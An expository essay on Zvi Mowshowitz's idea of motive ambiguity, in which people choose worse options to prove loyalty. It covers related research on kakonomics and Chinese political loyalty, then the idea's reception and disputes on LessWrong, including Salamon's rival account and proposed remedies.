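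*The LL game* (Gambetta and Origgi, 2012) is the main source on bad work as a way of earning trust. Gambetta and Origgi are Italian academics who made their careers abroad, and each had more than a hundred professional dealings with Italian universities, publishers and other institutions. They estimate that something went wrong 95% of the time. Workshops had half or twice the expected audience, and reimbursements shrank or never came. When they complained, the other side seemed more annoyed than sorry. One senior professor told Gambetta that "when you are good [at your work] you must apologize."

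Gambetta and Origgi suggest that some people who exchange favours or services prefer low quality on both sides. In an ordinary model of cheating, each person would most like to do poor work and receive good work in return. They propose a different ranking, in which each person gets 3 if both do poor work, 2 for doing poor work and receiving good, 1 if both do good work, and 0 for doing good work and receiving poor. Origgi had already given a name to this "weird preference for Low-quality payoffs" in *Kakonomics* (2011).

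One of their examples shows why someone might want to receive poor work. A university in Milan promises a lecturer €900 for 15 hours of teaching. He expects to get €600, months late, and plans to teach for 10 hours. The university knows this and doesn't mind. If it paid him promptly and in full, he would be embarrassed by his missing hours. If he taught all 15, he could complain about the missing money. Someone who does good work is free to expose the others, so they resent and avoid him. They look for partners who give credible signs of being lax, and the most credible signs come from people who can't do any better.

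This looks like Mowshowitz's factory, where a manager who does good work loses allies. Both parties even cover for the poor work by professing high standards, and students and the public bear much of the loss. But poor work also gives the lecturer five hours to spend with his family, so he would have a reason to do it even if nobody drew any conclusion from it. His laxity also reassures the university in a different way from the manager's poisoned river, because it leaves him with no standing to complain, whatever his motives are.

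The evidence is thin as well. Gambetta and Origgi treat their own experiences as a statistically significant sample, but two people's dealings, mostly in and around one country's academic life, can't show how common the behavior is in that country, let alone in general. They add a newspaper report of a police recording in which a professor says of a rejected candidate, "He was the best and we screwed him!" The rejected candidate's citation score was nearly six times that of the man who got the job. They concede that corruption and nepotism explain much of this kind of selection, and either would produce the same result without anyone valuing incompetence.

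Researchers have counted displays of loyalty more systematically in Chinese politics. The political scientist Victor Shih studied official newspapers from 2000 to 2004 and reported in 2008 that protégés of the former leader Jiang Zemin were more likely than others to repeat his doctrine, the "Three Represents". *Changing manners of displaying loyalties through ideological campaigns* (Zeng, 2016) found the reverse in provincial newspapers from 2005 to 2012, with protégés of Jiang and of his successor, Hu Jintao, less likely to echo their own patron's campaigns. Zeng suggests that leaders had stopped using the campaigns to check on known followers and begun using them to recruit new ones.

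The later pattern fits Mowshowitz's remark that people have no need to prove what everybody already knows, because a recognised protégé has less to prove than a newcomer. The earlier pattern suggests that patrons may want proof from their known followers anyway. But both studies count praise, so they don't show whether officials also chose worse policies for their provinces to please a patron.

The factory example has the least systematic support. Robert Jackall's interviews with American managers, the origin of the maze idea, can show how people in some companies thought about loyalty and advancement, but not how common a given kind of decision is. It is also hard for an outsider to tell why a manager neglected a plant, because skipping maintenance normally saves money in the short run. The manager in the essay saves nothing, and a researcher would have to establish that the same was true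 of a real case before ruling out an ordinary trade-off.

None of these studies isolates the strict case, in which someone chooses an option because it is worse and saves nothing by doing so. An experiment could isolate it by having players choose between two ways of doing a task that take the same effort and pay them the same, but one also destroys money meant for a charity. A second player would then hire one of them for a job in which concern for the charity is a handicap. If players destroyed more when the second player could see their choice, but not when she already knew how little they cared, they would be behaving as Mowshowitz says people do. To learn how often this happens at work, researchers would need records of decisions in which the harmless option was known to take no more money or effort, and managers have good reason not to keep them.

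## How did rationalist writers use and dispute the idea?

LessWrong's moderators "curated" Zvi Mowshowitz's essay, meaning that they recommended it to the whole site. In the comments, the moderator Raemon wrote that the concept had come up in the discussion of mazes but was easy to separate from it, and that he was glad to have a post about it alone.

The essay then went through the site's annual review, in which users vote on which of the previous year's posts made a significant intellectual contribution. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports that users nominated 400 posts. Of these, 121 received at least one written review and went to a final vote, in which 211 users took part. philh and DirectedEvolution wrote sceptical reviews of the essay. But Ben Pace left it off his list of posts he thought the voters were underrating, because he believed everyone already agreed with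 him about it.

In 2023 the LessWrong team printed the essay in *The Carving of Reality*, a set of four books containing 43 essays. *Book Launch* (2023) reproduces the foreword to the book on coordination. The foreword groups the essay with two others by Mowshowitz, one on simulacra levels and one on how organisations become mazes, as accounts of why some communication is systematically distorted. It acknowledges that they offer no solution. This description doesn't quite fit the factory example, where the boss learns the truth about the manager from the poisoned river. The distortion is in the meaning of a clean river, because the manager can't do something harmless without his boss reading a motive into it.

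### Sacrifices to the gods

Mowshowitz applied the idea to Covid-19 two days after publishing the essay, in one of his regular posts on the pandemic. He considered how the world would have coped in 2000, without modern internet and mobile technology. He thought the results might have been better in some ways, because countries would have had to either suppress the virus or accept that they couldn't. Technology had allowed them to make far larger sacrifices without dealing with the problem. He added that people had also become more willing to make such sacrifices, even when the trade-offs were similar, which he attributed partly to "fear of motive ambiguity". He thought people in an earlier period might have been willing to run challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

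Mowshowitz called useless measures of this kind "sacrifices to the gods", a phrase he was using before the essay appeared. One LessWrong commenter defended the phrase against the suspicion that it was merely a tribal insult, arguing that it stood for a specific model that people could prove or disprove, based on the economist Robin Hanson's theory of costly signalling. Another commenter set out to argue against this but was persuaded and wrote the model out.

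In this model, people make wasteful sacrifices to gain standing in their own group. They have to present the sacrifice as a solution to the problem, which gives them a reason to block measures that would work, since those would show that the sacrifice was unnecessary. They have to give up a lot because others judge who is doing the most for their side by how much each person gives up. The commenter predicted that simple, symbolic sacrifices would be prominent in any complicated crisis.

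People gain credit for waste in both this model and the essay, but from different audiences. If a mayor closes the playgrounds and voters believe that this stops the virus, they think better of the mayor because the measure looks useful. The factory manager's boss, however, has to know that poisoning the river was pointless. Wasteful pandemic rules are therefore better evidence for sacrifices to the gods than for motive ambiguity, but not strong evidence for either, because ignorance and fear of blame also lead to wasteful rules. A clear case of motive ambiguity would be an official who rejected a useful measure because its usefulness would make people doubt the official's commitment. Mowshowitz mentions the idea in one sentence of the Covid post and gives no such case.

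The commenter who wrote out the model also noticed that masks didn't fit it well, since they require little sacrifice and protect people. The commenter suggested that the real sacrifice was going without one at a large gathering, which was dangerous. Once one side had rejected masks, the other side could show loyalty by wearing them and benefit from doing so. This is an exception to Mowshowitz's argument, because a beneficial act can prove loyalty if the rival group refuses to do it.

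A reader of the Covid post objected that people today simply value human life more than people did in 1919 or 1350, and that this was mostly good. The reader accepted that signalling played some part, because the more a society values life, the more people gain by pretending to value it. But the reader also warned that people can come to prefer signalling explanations because these are easy to defend against any objection, rather than because they explain more. Mowshowitz replied that this was well put, though he didn't agree with all of it and didn't think it conflicted much with what he had written.

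### Bad teachers and blind candidates

Other readers tried the idea on new cases. alkjash, whose essay on pain and effort Mowshowitz had been answering, wondered whether it applied to mothers who stay at home, mathematicians who choose problems with no applications, and researchers who choose to be bad at teaching. The last case is the most promising, because a department might see good teaching as a sign of divided attention, just as ambitious managers see a hobby that way. But good lectures take time to prepare, so bad teaching is usually the result of an ordinary trade-off.

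The idea came up again in an argument about American politics. On LessWrong, a "scissors statement" is one that splits a community because each side finds the other's view of it incomprehensible. Anna Salamon asked why presidential candidates kept having this effect in *Scissors Statements for President?*, posted in the week of the 2024 election. She imagined one candidate who seems acceptable only to people who can't see problem A, and another who seems acceptable only to people who can't see problem B. Voters who can see A are then baffled by support for the first candidate, and voters who can see B by support for the second.

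One commenter on *Scissors Statements for President* suggested a "Motive Ambiguity-style" reason why parties would choose such candidates: a candidate might need a big and familiar blind spot to be acceptable to people who are used to the conflict. Supporters would wonder which side a candidate who saw both problems was on. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman went further and proposed that each side gets one problem wrong on purpose as a loyalty test. On his account, someone who joins a large organisation to work on problem A has to learn not to see problem B.

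Others in the thread preferred simpler explanations. One blamed the first-past-the-post voting system. Another said that everyone has something wrong with them, and that parties look for it in the opposing candidate and publicise it. This commenter allowed that a party might sometimes take an intentional blind spot as a sign of loyalty. But if a party's members can't see B themselves, they can pick a candidate who honestly can't see it either, and that candidate will reassure them at least as well as one who is pretending.

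### Salamon's rival explanation

In the comments on the original essay, Salamon had offered a different explanation of why organisations destroy things of value, one that doesn't require anyone to prove anything. She stressed that she wasn't confident in it.

She starts from the fact that predictability is useful. If you want pasta for dinner, you have to walk to the shop, buy the pasta and cook it, and the plan only works if you can rely on yourself to do each step. Organisations need the same reliability from their staff, and they build structures of management and deference to get it.

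Strong feelings make people less predictable, even when the feelings point in the right direction. Salamon's example is a surgeon, who would normally be advised not to operate on their own child. The surgeon wants the operation to succeed, but wanting it so badly may make it harder to keep a steady hand. She admitted that she hadn't checked whether this was true. She also noticed that she would hesitate to hire someone with a certain history of activism to work at the Center for Applied Rationality. She worried that it would become harder for the staff to think and plan together, not that the person would spend working hours on the cause. She didn't endorse this reaction.

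People therefore learn to keep some distance from what they care about most, and then feel uncomfortable around someone who hasn't. Salamon described talking with a friend after they watched the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. He spoke about wanting to be warm and human, and she kept finding reasons to interrupt him or think about her laundry. They later noticed that she had been instinctively signalling to him that his openness was strange or bad.

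She then applied this to the factory. Suppose many people at the widget company would like to protect the river but have detached themselves from that wish. A manager who visibly protects the river revives the wish, which makes them less predictable to themselves and to the company, so they discourage him. The river is harmed even though none of them wants that. Salamon saw the same pressure among children who mock a "goody two-shoes" because they partly want to be good and partly want to be rid of that desire.

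Salamon gave two reasons why an organisation might carry this too far. People at the centre can see their own aims but not everyone else's, so they overestimate the value of their own control. It is also easier to ban a concern than to work out how much weight it deserves. A company that pursues both profit and clean rivers needs a shared understanding of how much of one to give up for the other, but it needs no such understanding to forbid people to worry about rivers. Still, she wasn't sure that these pressures were enough to produce a full maze.

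Salamon's account and Mowshowitz's make different predictions about a manager who keeps the river clean and tells everyone, with a shrug, that the lawyers insisted. In Salamon's account, this should satisfy his colleagues, because they don't have to watch anyone care, but in Mowshowitz's it shouldn't satisfy his boss, because a secret environmentalist could tell the same story. Salamon's account therefore explains well why colleagues punish open concern, but under it a manager has little reason to poison a river that he could quietly leave clean.

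Salamon agreed that asking the price of the wine can spoil a romantic evening, but she thought this was because it makes everyone think about money and breaks the mood. She pointed out that she didn't mind hearing the same people talk about caring about money in most other settings. If the problem were that the question exposed someone as stingy, she should have minded then too. She accepted that some people do avoid the question to show that money doesn't matter to them.

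Salamon thought her account might also explain what Mowshowitz called "Moloch's Army". Moloch is LessWrong's shorthand for competition that destroys what people value even though none of them wants it to. Moloch's Army was his name for people who oppose everything of value, a mindset missing from his mazes sequence. As he sketched them, they don't believe in calculation at all, and care about virtues and emotional associations instead of consequences. He thought they promoted others like themselves, were surprisingly common among the powerful, and were necessary to mazes. Two years after the sequence, he wrote that he still owed the world an explanation of them.

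Salamon's account explains part of it. Colleagues who feel uneasy when someone cares about the river gain nothing by discouraging him, and they may do it without having thought about it. They might also promote one another, since people who have suppressed the same feelings will be comfortable together. But they still want good things underneath, and most valuable things at a company, such as working machines, don't disturb anybody. Her account doesn't explain how people could come to oppose everything of value, and it's not clear that such people exist.

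### Is the essay too cynical?

Some readers thought Mowshowitz had made ordinary behaviour look worse than it is. The commenter Unreal retold the factory story in two ways. In one version, the manager's superiors would much prefer a clean river, but they give so little feedback that he misjudges what they want. Desperate for their approval, he poisons it. They assume he is still learning the job and let the mistake pass without comment. In the other version, he is right that they will promote him for poisoning the river, but the reason is that the whole system is corrupt. Good work brings no reward and everything depends on connections, as in the Soviet Union under Stalin.

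Unreal did the same for the dinner. A husband might choose the restaurant he dislikes because he believes that love means suffering, or because his wife feels secure only when he seems less happy. Or nothing may be wrong, and he enjoys giving her a treat, wants to practise being content wherever he is, or knows that taking turns will give them more variety. Unreal thought these explanations matched reality better than the essay did. Even if the essay was accurate enough, Unreal feared that its bitter outlook would make readers less trusting and less willing to try, and considered this a serious harm.

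Unreal's misreading manager is the most useful of these alternatives, because he shows that people may send the signal even when nobody is asking for it. He has the motive that Mowshowitz describes, but his superiors don't have the one Mowshowitz attributes to them. Superiors who want a clean river can therefore solve the problem by saying so. Another commenter, PoignardAzur, described a similar experience outside work. People are told that others will think less of them for doing something the efficient way, but when they do it that way, their lives get easier and nobody notices or cares.

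The corrupt company that Unreal offers as an alternative is less of an objection, because in Mowshowitz's mazes, too, good work hardly counts and allies decide who gets promoted. Unreal disputes how far such places resemble ordinary life.

A year later, Jasnah Kholin commented with the harsher charge that the essay demonstrates its own thesis, because it gives up accuracy and predictive power to be cynical, much as the manager gives up the river to look loyal. Jasnah Kholin saw no evidence for the essay's claims, and argued that a theory's unpleasantness doesn't make it more likely to be true. That is right, and it applies to anyone who finds the essay convincing because it is bleak. But Jasnah Kholin also gave no evidence for the reply that people don't behave this way.

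A commenter called daig challenged the word "worse". Daig argued that a couple at a restaurant are trying to be a committed couple as well as enjoy the food, so a choice that looks wasteful if you consider only the food may be best for the evening as a whole, and no value is destroyed. Rudi C replied that this only means the coordination is worth more to the couple than what they gave up for it, and that it leaves out any harm to outsiders. The reply is even stronger for the factory, because the town gets no share of whatever the manager and his boss gain.

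### What could people do about it?

Mowshowitz ended by asking how people could treat more situations as ordinary trade-offs, and several readers tried to answer. Ericf's advice to anyone with even a little power was to reward people who weigh real pros and cons, especially when you disagree with their decision. Ericf thought this mattered most for parents, who decide what behaviour to reward in their children. The advice is good for a parent or a well-meaning boss, but the boss in the factory wants the river poisoned and has no reason to follow it.

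ADifferentAnonymous proposed giving the behaviour a disapproving name, "self-hazing", so that people might notice when someone expected it of them and consider whether they wanted to do it. The name comes from the initiation rituals of American student fraternities, which are unpleasant for new members and bring no one any tangible benefit. ADifferentAnonymous had little hope for upper-middle managers, but thought companies might struggle to find enough competent junior managers willing to do it.

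One difficulty is that not everyone disapproves of hazing. An anonymous commenter replied that being hazed at university was one of the most meaningful experiences of their life, and that their friends felt the same. DirectedEvolution mentioned the American paratroopers of *Band of Brothers*, whose captain gave them a big spaghetti dinner and then made them run up a mountain until they vomited. They disliked him, but some thought he had made them more loyal to one another. Another difficulty is that a new word works only if people can see that a choice was pointless, and a manager who can plausibly blame the budget can deny that it was.

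Salamon suggested a smaller change, saying what is good instead of what is bad. If a group mainly condemns some kind of person, its members may make sacrifices just to show that they aren't that kind. She also worried about people who use sacrifice as an excuse, such as a start-up team that works punishing hours so that nobody can blame it for missing a deadline. DirectedEvolution proposed finding better measures of success. For a relationship, the affection two people show is a better measure than the misery they endure for each other, although affection can also mislead if they pursue it mindlessly.

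The foreword to *The Carving of Reality* describes a practice that may have worked this way, though it doesn't make the connection. During the pandemic, housemates often had to negotiate over every visit because some were more cautious than others. The website microCOVID.org let them estimate the risk of each activity and agree on a budget, and some households charged a dollar for each unit of risk. A housemate who stayed within the budget could treat seeing a friend as an ordinary trade-off, without having to show how seriously they took the virus. This was possible because the housemates could roughly measure what they cared about, which is harder to do with loyalty.

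jimmy gave the fullest answer. On a small scale, he thought, the problem isn't very hard. Take your spouse to the restaurant you both like, and marry someone who can see that you care about both of you. The effort you save on needless sacrifices is then available for the ones that matter. He also recommended welcoming small accusations of selfishness when you can afford to, and treating them playfully, because a person who really cares can expect the truth to show. If you can't joke about something, stop and find out why.

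He thought it got much harder on a larger scale. A politician or manager can't walk away from everyone who doesn't understand, and has little time for each person who remains. jimmy suggested starting groups and institutions that work on better principles, hoping they would outcompete the rest. But he warned that a politician who refuses to do favours for donors has to be able to expect those donors to gain more from a richer society, and from recognition for doing the right thing, than from a rival who promises them a larger share of a poorer one.
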